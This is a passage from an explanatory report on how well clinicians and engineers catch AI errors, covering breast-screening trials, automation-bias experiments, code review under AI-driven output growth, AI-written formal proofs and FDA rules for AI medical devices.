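The NHS is keeping double reading in breast screening while it waits for EDITH's results, and Zhang reports that a good result might allow a single radiologist to read some of the images. EDITH should also show whether MASAI's results hold for other AI products and for Britain's longer gap between screenings. According to ISRCTN, the investigators will randomly assign one product to each centre. On triage days, mammograms with a very high AI score will always go to arbitration, whereas in MASAI the readers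 decided whether to send them.

MASAI's AI group had about 1.5 more recalls per 1,000 women than its control group, so a similar result would fall narrowly within EDITH's limit of two.

ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, largely because they are short of radiologists, and that randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and Britain. The European panel regards MASAI as confirming that AI-supported reading has a role in future screening. That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how many human readers to keep.

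If a region can't find enough radiologists for double reading, the alternative to AI-supported reading may be longer waits or unaided single reading, and AI-supported reading could be better than either. A programme that has two readers available gives up more by dropping one.

### High scores on simulated cases

AI has done even better against doctors in tests without patients. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

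These large differences are good evidence that the AI is better at this task. They don't establish that a hospital no longer needs a doctor to check the AI's diagnosis, because the separate scores of any two checkers don't show how far their errors overlap. The doctors might have solved all of the hard cases that the AI got wrong, or none. Even where the doctors were right, someone would still have to recognise when to believe them over the AI.

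The hard cases were also chosen for being unusual, since journals have little reason to publish a case of ordinary chest infection. The AI's score on them doesn't measure how often it would suspect a rare disease in patients who don't have it, and the sepsis alarms showed that false positives can easily outnumber true ones. The emergency cases are a better guide to everyday practice, but they too were simulations.

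In a simulation based on a written case, someone has already examined the patient and decided what to record. Real patients forget symptoms or describe them badly, and real tests can be slow, painful or unavailable. The physicians were generalists, whereas hospitals normally refer their most difficult cases to specialists.

A simulated case ends with a diagnosis, so it can't show what happens to a patient who receives the wrong one. MASAI's investigators followed women for two years after screening, so they could count the 82 in the AI group whose cancers surfaced later. *Augmentation or erosion* similarly treats open-ended diagnosis separately from breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials and where it finds the strongest evidence of benefit from AI.

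To justify dropping a specialist's second opinion, for example, a hospital could randomly assign patients to the usual process or to one in which AI replaces that opinion, then compare missed diagnoses, needless tests and harm. If 1% of patients normally had a serious missed diagnosis and the hospital allowed the same 20% margin as MASAI, the trial would need roughly 47,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of passing, assuming the two processes were equally good.

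## Experiments on whether clinicians catch AI errors

The MASAI trial measured how well radiologists and software did together, but not how often radiologists noticed that the software was wrong. Researchers measure this by deliberately giving clinicians incorrect AI advice. Doing so during real patient care would be unethical, so these experiments use old scans and written cases.

### Radiologists given wrong readings

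In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each one, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
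|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, nobody read the mammograms without AI for comparison, so these figures don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. The correct suggestions may account for part of the gap. An error rate of 30% is also unrealistic. Radiologists might soon stop trusting software that is wrong so often, or they might be even less alert to errors that are much rarer.

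In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) compared readers' performance with and without a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided, then read them again with the software six weeks later. The software had missed cancer in 14 of the cases. The typical reader found 71% of those cancers when reading alone and 39% with the software.

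The reader and the software had become less independent. If software misses 10% of cancers and the reader finds 71% of those, together they miss 2.9% of all cancers. If the reader finds only 39%, they miss 6.1%. A hospital that estimated the safety of the pair from the reader's unaided performance would predict less than half the actual number of missed cancers.

The readers did better with the software on 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such image, on which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm unaided and only two did with the software. Readers can examine a wrong mark and reject it, but they have no mark to examine when the software misses something.

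The study was a small pilot, and two-thirds of its cases were cancers, far more than in ordinary screening. The effect on missed cancers is large enough to take seriously, but it could be much larger or smaller in a clinic.

Experience may protect better against false alarms than against missed findings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists looked for weak, bulging arteries on brain scans. When the AI marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 readings both with and without AI.

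### Doctors given wrong advice by a chatbot

Doctors can check the reasons a chatbot gives for its advice, but fluent reasoning may also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a mid-2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

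Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That average includes three cases in which both groups had good advice. If those three cases were unaffected, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. The loss might have been larger if every participant had consulted the chatbot, since only about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

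The trial shows that a course on AI's weaknesses was not enough to protect these physicians from the chatbot's errors. It had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether they would have been better off without one.

Review can also fail on much simpler work. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors checked AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to adequately address each error, and doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error.

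Other results are more encouraging. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which physicians' accuracy held steady when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, although laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Garbled sentences are easy to notice, especially for someone who heard the conversation. The review also warns that omissions are harder to catch, which fits what happened with the missed cancers.

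### Detection rates after staff had grown used to AI

A human check may also weaken over time if doctors stop practising the skill it depends on. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in colonoscopies without AI. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the software was introduced to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

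The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a real loss of skill within three months would be alarming. But several other things changed at about the same time and could also explain the drop. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have worked faster, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The later patients were also slightly younger and more often male. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but in more than a third of cases they didn't know why the patient had come.

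The results of colonoscopies with AI are another reason for caution. Their adenoma detection rate was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before the software was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. If the software helps doctors find adenomas, one would expect the rate to rise unless the doctors had become worse by more than the software could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest drops, which can happen by chance after an unusually good period.

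The centres randomised patients to days with or without AI, which only allows a comparison between the two kinds of day. To test for loss of skill, researchers would need to assign some doctors to use AI and others not to, then measure both groups without it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study, calls that study's findings reassuring. Loss of skill is a plausible risk, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that doctors follow wrong advice.

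The possibility still matters for a hospital that plans to fall back on its doctors when the software fails, as Sleipner's engineers fell back on hand calculation.

### Attempts to make review more effective

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the obvious remedy of having clinicians reach a conclusion before seeing the AI's. The 70 US clinicians used a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its own diagnosis with theirs. Those who judged first scored 82% and those who saw the AI first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

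One reason may be that the clinicians influenced the AI. Clinicians who judged first pasted their answers into the system, and in 48% of a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list then included all three of their diagnoses. When the AI went first, all three appeared in both lists in only 3% of cases. Keeping the two opinions independent therefore means that neither the clinician nor the AI sees the other's answer until both are final.

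The AI in this trial was usually right, so seeing its answer early mostly helped. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether judging first protects doctors when the AI is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides some. In that study, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but physicians abandoned their correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong.

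Showing sources did not reliably help physicians tell good advice from bad. They kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so someone already persuaded by the AI may have been more inclined to see support. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

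A warning about uncertainty worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases using advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three different language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

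That is a useful gain, though the trial can't show which part of the warning produced it. The trial may also overstate the benefit in practice, because the researchers inserted the errors, and other models may spot a planted error more easily than one a chatbot makes by itself. Earlier experiments showed that different models often make the same mistake, and in those cases the light would probably be green.

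Dratsch suggested in RSNA's news pages that making users feel accountable for their decisions could reduce automation bias. Hospitals could also plant known errors in routine work and count how many the reviewers catch, as Biro and colleagues did in their simulation, provided that someone removes the errors before they reach a patient. If reviewers caught about half of 100 planted errors, the hospital would know their true catch rate to within roughly ten percentage points. None of these trials tested whether planted errors make reviewers more careful.

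### When the doctor makes the result worse

In a trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 did significantly worse than GPT-4 by itself, although many people expect a doctor with AI to do better than either alone. GPT-4 had a median score of 92%, while physicians without it scored 74% on the same cases. Everett and colleagues designed their system after that trial. In the newer trial, the AI alone averaged 87%, slightly above both groups of clinicians who used it, but that difference could be due to chance.

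*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a randomised study of 101 US generalist physicians, who wrote management plans for cases drawn from questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' plans, but the plans still scored below those of many AI systems working alone.

The physicians often left out good suggestions from the AI. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, those plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the AI as they had used it. The physicians contributed valuable points that the AI had missed, but they combined them poorly with its suggestions.

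The scoring may exaggerate the physicians' disadvantage because it often counted a step as missing when a plan implied it without stating it, and a busy doctor is likely to write less than a chatbot. Following the AI systems' advice alone could still have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, mostly because the advice left something out.

Whether a reviewer improves on the AI depends on two rates: the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects (c) and the share of its correct answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones (f). If the AI is right in a proportion a of cases, review raises accuracy only when

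c × (1 − a) > f × a.

The table shows what this means for a reviewer who corrects 40% of the AI's errors.

| AI accuracy | AI errors in 1,000 cases | Errors the reviewer corrects | Share of correct answers the reviewer can spoil before review does net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 10% |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 4.4% |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | 0.4% |

As the AI improves, even a good reviewer can easily do more harm than good by overruling it. Errors also become rarer, which probably makes it harder for the reviewer to stay alert. Emanuel and colleagues argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians who control AI, at least on five cognitive tasks. In its summary of their article, epocrates notes that regulation and liability rules are still based on the assumption that a human supervises the AI.

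These results don't justify dropping sign-off altogether. The table counts all errors equally, but stopping one fatal prescription may outweigh making several needless changes to harmless advice. The trials also gave the doctor and the AI the same written case. In a clinic, the doctor may have information that the AI lacks, such as signs that the record belongs to another patient, so human review is more likely to help.

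These experiments do undermine the assumption that a clinician's signature makes an AI's output safe. A hospital that relies on sign-off to catch errors should measure c and f with its own staff and software, including on cases where the AI has missed something. If reviewers spoil too many correct answers, the hospital could send disagreements to a second clinician, as EDITH does with conflicting readings, instead of letting one person overrule the AI. If reviewers mostly leave out good suggestions, it could ask them to record a reason for each rejection. That would help with the omissions Wu and colleagues found, but it might push doctors towards accepting bad advice, so the hospital would need to test it on wrong suggestions too.

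## Field studies of engineers checking AI-written software and designs

Like the clinicians in those experiments, engineers who use AI to write code or draft designs have to catch its errors. Existing rules about tools and about people partly determine how much depends on whether the engineers succeed.

### When a tool needs its own approval

Under the standard DO-178C, aviation engineers must show that a software tool is dependable enough for its job if it replaces or automates a required step, unless someone verifies its output as they would a colleague's work. This is called qualifying the tool, and a companion standard, DO-330, explains how to do it. Tan (2026) notes in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that the required level of qualification depends on how the tool could affect the software and how critical that software is. Of the five levels, Level 1 is the most demanding.

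| What the tool could do | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the product, as a code generator might | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Miss an error, when engineers have also cut back a different check because of the tool | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Miss an error, with no other check cut back | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If nobody verified the level A code an AI model wrote, the model would need qualification at level 1, which takes about as much evidence as level A software. A language model would have the same problems with requirements and traceability as a runway network. Companies will therefore probably leave the AI unqualified and verify everything it writes. An AI reviewer likewise needs qualification if it replaces a human reviewer, but not if it only adds comments for the human to consider.

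This is a sensible rule, but it works only if verification is as effective on AI-written code as on human-written code and people have time to do it.

### Who may sign a design

In the United States, licensed engineers may seal a design only if they were in "responsible charge" of the work. The model law that many state licensing boards draw on defines this as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) goes further and holds that the engineer must take part from conception to completion, and that reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them is not enough.

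Taken literally, this would bar an engineer from sealing a complete bridge design produced by an AI, even after checking it thoroughly. An engineer who chose the bridge type, set the loads and had the AI draw the details would be in a much stronger position.

In Case 24-02, NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considered an engineer who had used AI to draft a report on a groundwater pollutant and AI-assisted software to produce plans for changes at the site. The engineer reviewed the report carefully but gave the plans only a cursory look, and the client found that the plans had wrong dimensions and missing safety features. The board found the engineer at fault for failing to keep responsible charge of the plans and for giving the client's confidential information to the AI without permission. It did not object to the use of AI itself.

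The rule makes it clear who is to blame, which should encourage care. But a tired engineer can still overlook a missing valve, and Tan points out that a record that a person accepted the work does not show that the work is correct. Many states also exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from the rule.

### What happened to review when output doubled

The most detailed record of how well engineers keep reviewing code as AI writes more of it comes from a company with no safety-critical products. In June 2025, the technology chief of a firm that sells customer-support software asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews,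 rose from 21.2 per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored.

AI may not account for all of this increase. He and colleagues compared developers who adopted the tools with their coworkers in the same month, and attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to AI. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so the researchers can't tell what caused it.

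The total number of changes grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

People did more reviewing in total. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were later about 310. If the percentages cover the same periods, the number that received a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

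AI-authored changes were no less likely to get a human review than other changes by the same developer in the same month. Reviewers had too many changes of every kind to check, and did not skip AI's in particular. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI, also found no gap in human review rates when it weighted its figures by contributor. Without that weighting, the rate for AI changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower than for other changes, which suggests that a small number of prolific people account for the gap.

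### Why reverts are a weak measure of safety

At the customer-support firm, the share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly. He and colleagues also found no sign of extra bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-authored change. They take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems fair, but they warn that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

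Someone reverts a change only after noticing that it caused trouble. That may take an hour on a busy website, but a fault in an emergency shutdown system may go unnoticed until there is an emergency. Even with 1,000 machines running continuously, one of the once-in-5,000-years faults that Littlewood and Strigini mention would take an average of five years to appear. The study by He and colleagues had ten months of data after the company set its target.

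Dangerous faults are also too rare to change the revert rate noticeably. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes and reverts 2% of them, or 200. If weaker review let through five more faults that could kill someone, and the company found and reverted every one, the total would be 205. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that size. Engineers may also fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and the revert rate doesn't include those fixes.

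An aircraft supplier could not let a third of its changes skip human review, because DO-178C requires reviews and, at the higher levels, often requires that someone other than the author do them. But the standard doesn't limit how many changes a reviewer can approve in a day, and a hurried approval may look much like a careful one in the records. He et al. recommend planning for review capacity as well as output, and deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. For safety-critical code, the simplest way to apply this advice would be to limit changes to the number reviewers can handle.

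AI might increase output less at firms that make safety-critical products, because these products often run on old code. At one company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

### Embedded software

There is less evidence from companies closer to safety-critical work. For *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, Sun and Staron (2026) interviewed ten senior engineers and technical experts at four companies in communications, electronics, energy control and machinery. All four companies were trying out AI for embedded software, which runs inside a device and often has to respond within strict time limits.

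Engineers at these companies kept people in control. One engineer at the machinery company said that a developer using the AI "cannot just take the code, needs to rewrite it". At the electronics company, engineers got much better code by letting the AI run the compiler and correct its own mistakes. Several of the companies also used AI to write tests.

Compilers give good feedback because their checks don't depend on the AI's assumptions, although they catch only code that breaks the rules of the language. AI-written tests are riskier because the model can make the same mistake in both the code and the tests. For example, it may read "within 50 milliseconds" as an average when the engineer meant a maximum, and the faulty code could then pass the faulty tests.

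Some teams had begun to store the instructions they give the AI under version control, as they do with code. This makes the instructions traceable, but it can't fully restore traceability, because the same instructions may produce different code on another day or with another version of the model. An engineer repairing a machine ten years from now may also have no access to the model that wrote its software. The company therefore has to keep and verify the code itself, and treat the instructions as background.

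The interviews show what experienced engineers think is prudent, but Sun and Staron did not measure how many AI errors these engineers catch. People who volunteer that they check everything may check less than they believe, as the doctors who approved faulty patient messages did.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

If people can't review everything, a machine-checked proof might do part of the job. Until recently, such proofs were too expensive for almost any company. The best-known example is the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

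In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its model Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. A library is ready-made code that other programs use, for example to read a file format.

The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether any crash it. The researchers automatically turned these tests into formal statements that no permitted input causes a crash, and Claude wrote the proofs. A separate program, Rocq, checked each step. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, and that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

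The proofs cover inputs of up to 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, and fuzzing could only ever try a tiny fraction of them.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), however, the proofs cover only 239 specific entry points into the libraries, so a function that no fuzz test reaches has no proof. Each proof shows that the compiled program will finish normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own built-in checks. The proofs apply to programs for RISC-V, a type of processor, running in a mathematical model of the computer. OpenNET says the model excludes multiple threads running at once, code that the program loads while it runs, and hardware faults.

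The comparison with seL4 is uneven because the seL4 team proved that its code does what the specification requires, whereas most of the new proofs show only that a program doesn't crash. A program that always calculated ten times the right dose of a drug would still pass such a check if it never crashed.

AI can also help prove more ambitious properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, such as that a stolen key does not expose earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read the specifications and descriptions in 130 hours, but reading the whole proof would take about 18 working years.

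Aviation's rules for qualifying software tools are well suited to having an AI write a proof and a separate program check it. The AI would probably not need to be qualified, since the checker verifies its output. The checker would need to be qualified, but it is a much smaller program and gives the same answer every time.

### What the checker cannot check

Like those accepted in aviation, these proofs can't show that a specification is correct, and wrong specifications were the problem in the Ariane 5 and 737 MAX accidents.

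Ji (2026), in *AI as Consumer and Participant*, gives a neat example, adapted from the official documentation of a modelling language for engineers. A requirement states that a car must stop from 100 km/h within 10 metres on a poor road. The model is well formed and any tool will accept it, but

deceleration = v² / 2d = (27.8 m/s)² / (2 × 10 m) ≈ 38.6 m/s²,

which is nearly four times the acceleration of gravity and more than tyres can deliver on any road. Ordinary tyres would need about 50 metres even on dry asphalt. Ji asked Claude about the requirement and it spotted the impossibility at once. AI can evidently help with validation too. But it relied on general knowledge of physics, since nothing in the model recorded where the 10 metres came from, and it would have had less to go on if the figure had been a plausible but wrong 60.

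When AI also writes the specification, a successful proof may mean very little. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced another team's method for generating programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. On a standard set of short programming problems, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of these, 94.7% contained no statement of what the result should be, so the checker had confirmed only basics, such as that the program finishes. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs referred to a separately defined specification.

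These figures reflect what counted as "verified" more than what the model can do, because the examples in the original team's prompt also lacked such statements. Vempaty and colleagues' own method requires every program to refer to a specification, but 11.5% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 14.8% on another.

A program can be proved to meet its specification and still be wrong if the specification is too weak. For example, an elevator program could satisfy one such specification by always returning zero. One ordinary test would reveal the error, so tests written by someone who has not seen the specification are worth keeping even after a proof.

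Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in this view, but the Dafny results support it.

Theorem's *lf-lean* proposes that people write one generator that produces specifications for a whole class of tasks, then let AI complete any number of those tasks without further review. This works for translating between formal languages because the requirement is always that the translation mean the same as the original. The requirement that software not crash is similarly general. The requirements for a brake and an infusion pump have much less in common, and an error in the generator would affect every product that relied on it.

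Proof can therefore replace human review for errors that engineers can define once, such as misuse of memory, and it will do that job far better than a reviewer with hundreds of changes to read.

### Deciding which AI outputs to admit

Tan's framework, published in October 2026, can be used to decide this for each piece of work. An engineer divides a project into units and assigns each one an arrangement, a test for accepting the result and, where possible, a fallback if it fails.

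| Arrangement | When it suits | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| AI produces, a fixed check decides | Engineers can state the requirement precisely enough for a program to check | The shape of a part |
| AI produces, a statistical rule decides | The same task recurs often, with known correct answers | Sorting inspection photographs |
| AI produces, an authorised person decides | Acceptance needs judgement | A draft report |
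| AI advises, a person produces | The decision itself needs judgement | Choosing a design concept |
| Existing software, no AI | A proven tool already does the job | Calculating stresses |
| No AI at all | AI adds nothing, or rules forbid it | Final approval |

The statistical option is the most restrictive. The rule of three applies to it, and Tan notes that the guarantee covers only the configuration tested, so testing must start again whenever the model is updated. A firm that designs four bridges a year will therefore never have enough examples to use this option.

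Tan tried the framework on a structural analysis of part of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing, which he divided into 17 units. He set the criteria before starting. An AI wrote a program to generate the spar's geometry, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. Conventional software then calculated the stresses.

This kind of software divides a structure into small elements, as the Sleipner program did, and engineers repeat the calculation with finer elements to see whether the answer settles. Some of the stresses looked acceptable, but there was too little evidence that they had settled, so Tan referred them to engineering judgement instead of counting them as passes. Someone under pressure to finish could easily have accepted them.

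Setting the criteria first also fits the idea of responsible charge, since the engineer makes the important decisions before the AI produces anything. But the framework doesn't make those decisions easier. Someone still has to judge whether the 23 checks cover the spar's requirements, and Tan states that approving a formal version of a requirement does not prove that it matches the original.

He demonstrated his own framework in a single run, and he does not claim that the run shows the spar is safe or the process is faster. The AI's program was accepted the first time, so the run provides little evidence of how well the checks would catch a bad one. A company could test the checks by planting errors, such as a spar wall two millimetres too thin.

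## Disputes over changing the rules for medical devices and nuclear plants

The engineers in those studies mostly had to fit AI into existing rules, but US officials are now reconsidering the rules for medical devices and nuclear plants. The FDA has asked whether some AI devices could go on sale with less evidence if manufacturers monitored them more closely afterwards. The NRC has to decide on new reactors faster than before, while technology companies offer to draft the safety documents with AI.

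### How AI devices reach the US market

The FDA divides medical devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices are in the middle class and take the 510(k) route, which relies on similarity to a product already on sale, called a predicate. The new product must have the same intended use as the predicate. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question. A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate can take the De Novo route, after which other manufacturers may use it as their predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

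The 510(k) comparison saves manufacturers from proving again what is already known about a familiar kind of product, but small losses in accuracy can add up from one product to the next. Suppose the first program in a line misses 10% of cancers, and reviewers accept each new one if it misses at most one percentage point more than its predecessor. The sixth program could miss 15%, even though each comparison showed only a small loss.

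Generative AI, which produces new text or images, is harder to compare because a patient can type anything into a chatbot, whereas a mammography program takes in an X-ray and returns a score. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports that the agency cleared a product from UpDoc in December 2025. In that product, a language model handles the conversation, but a fixed protocol operates behind it and a clinician supervises. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The two may disagree about whether a model that only handles the conversation counts as regulated use.

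### Changes approved in advance

A clearance covers the version that the FDA reviewed. If a later change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer normally needs a new clearance, which is a burden for a company that retrains its software every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets it obtain permission in advance. For a mammography program, the plan might contain:

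1. the permitted change, such as retraining on images from two new models of scanner
2. the test, such as 5,000 stored mammograms on which the new version must find at least as many cancers as the old one, with no more false alarms
3. an assessment of what the change could make worse and how the test would reveal it.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If the retrained program passes, the manufacturer can release it without asking the agency again. If it fails, or if the company wants to change something else, the ordinary rules apply. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

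Repeating the whole test after each change is a sensible way to keep change control for software whose weights nobody can trace. But a manufacturer can keep retraining until a version passes. If a version that falls slightly short of the standard has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that tries ten of them has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test images.

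Generative devices add another difficulty because many of them run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model owned by another company that may update it without warning. Innolitics has suggested repeating the device's tests every night to catch such updates. The FDA has raised the idea of voluntary, confidential files in which model developers would describe their training data and known failures in healthcare, and commit to announcing updates. It acknowledges that these developers have little incentive to disclose anything, so a contract with the device maker may work better.

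### A discussion paper that is not policy

The FDA published its ideas for regulating generative AI devices on 18 August 2026, in a 30-page paper with 26 questions for the public. The page introducing it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper "does not represent draft or final guidance" and does not propose a change of policy. The agency also left open whether existing law would allow what the paper describes. The comment period closed on 19 October.

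Binding rules or formal guidance may be a long way off. Covington points out that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance took years longer. Officials still want to move quickly. Michelle Tarver, head of the FDA's device centre, said in the agency's announcement that patients and clinicians deserve an approach that "keeps pace with the rapid innovation" in digital health.

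The paper sorts devices by risk along two axes. The first is how independently the device acts. The least independent devices give information without recommending anything, such as a heart disease risk score. Others direct the user towards an action or act under a clinician's supervision, and the most independent act alone. The second axis is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. Telling a patient to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high. Similarly, MedTech Dive contrasts a device that prescribes antibiotics for a sore throat with one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

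The FDA would judge a device by what it does in practice, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not turn a recommendation into mere information. Testers would evaluate whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general facts can drift into telling a patient what to do. A device that sent everyone to hospital would also do badly, since needless emergency visits would count as harm.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes with the probability and severity of harm in the usual risk assessment for devices. Independence stands in for probability because nobody is there to catch an autonomous device's mistakes. But in the experiments with wrong AI suggestions, people often failed to catch them, so a supervised device may be much closer to an autonomous one than its place on the grid implies. The FDA's list of things to test includes automation bias, and manufacturers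 that want credit for supervision should have to show that it catches the device's mistakes.

### Testing a device as one tests a doctor

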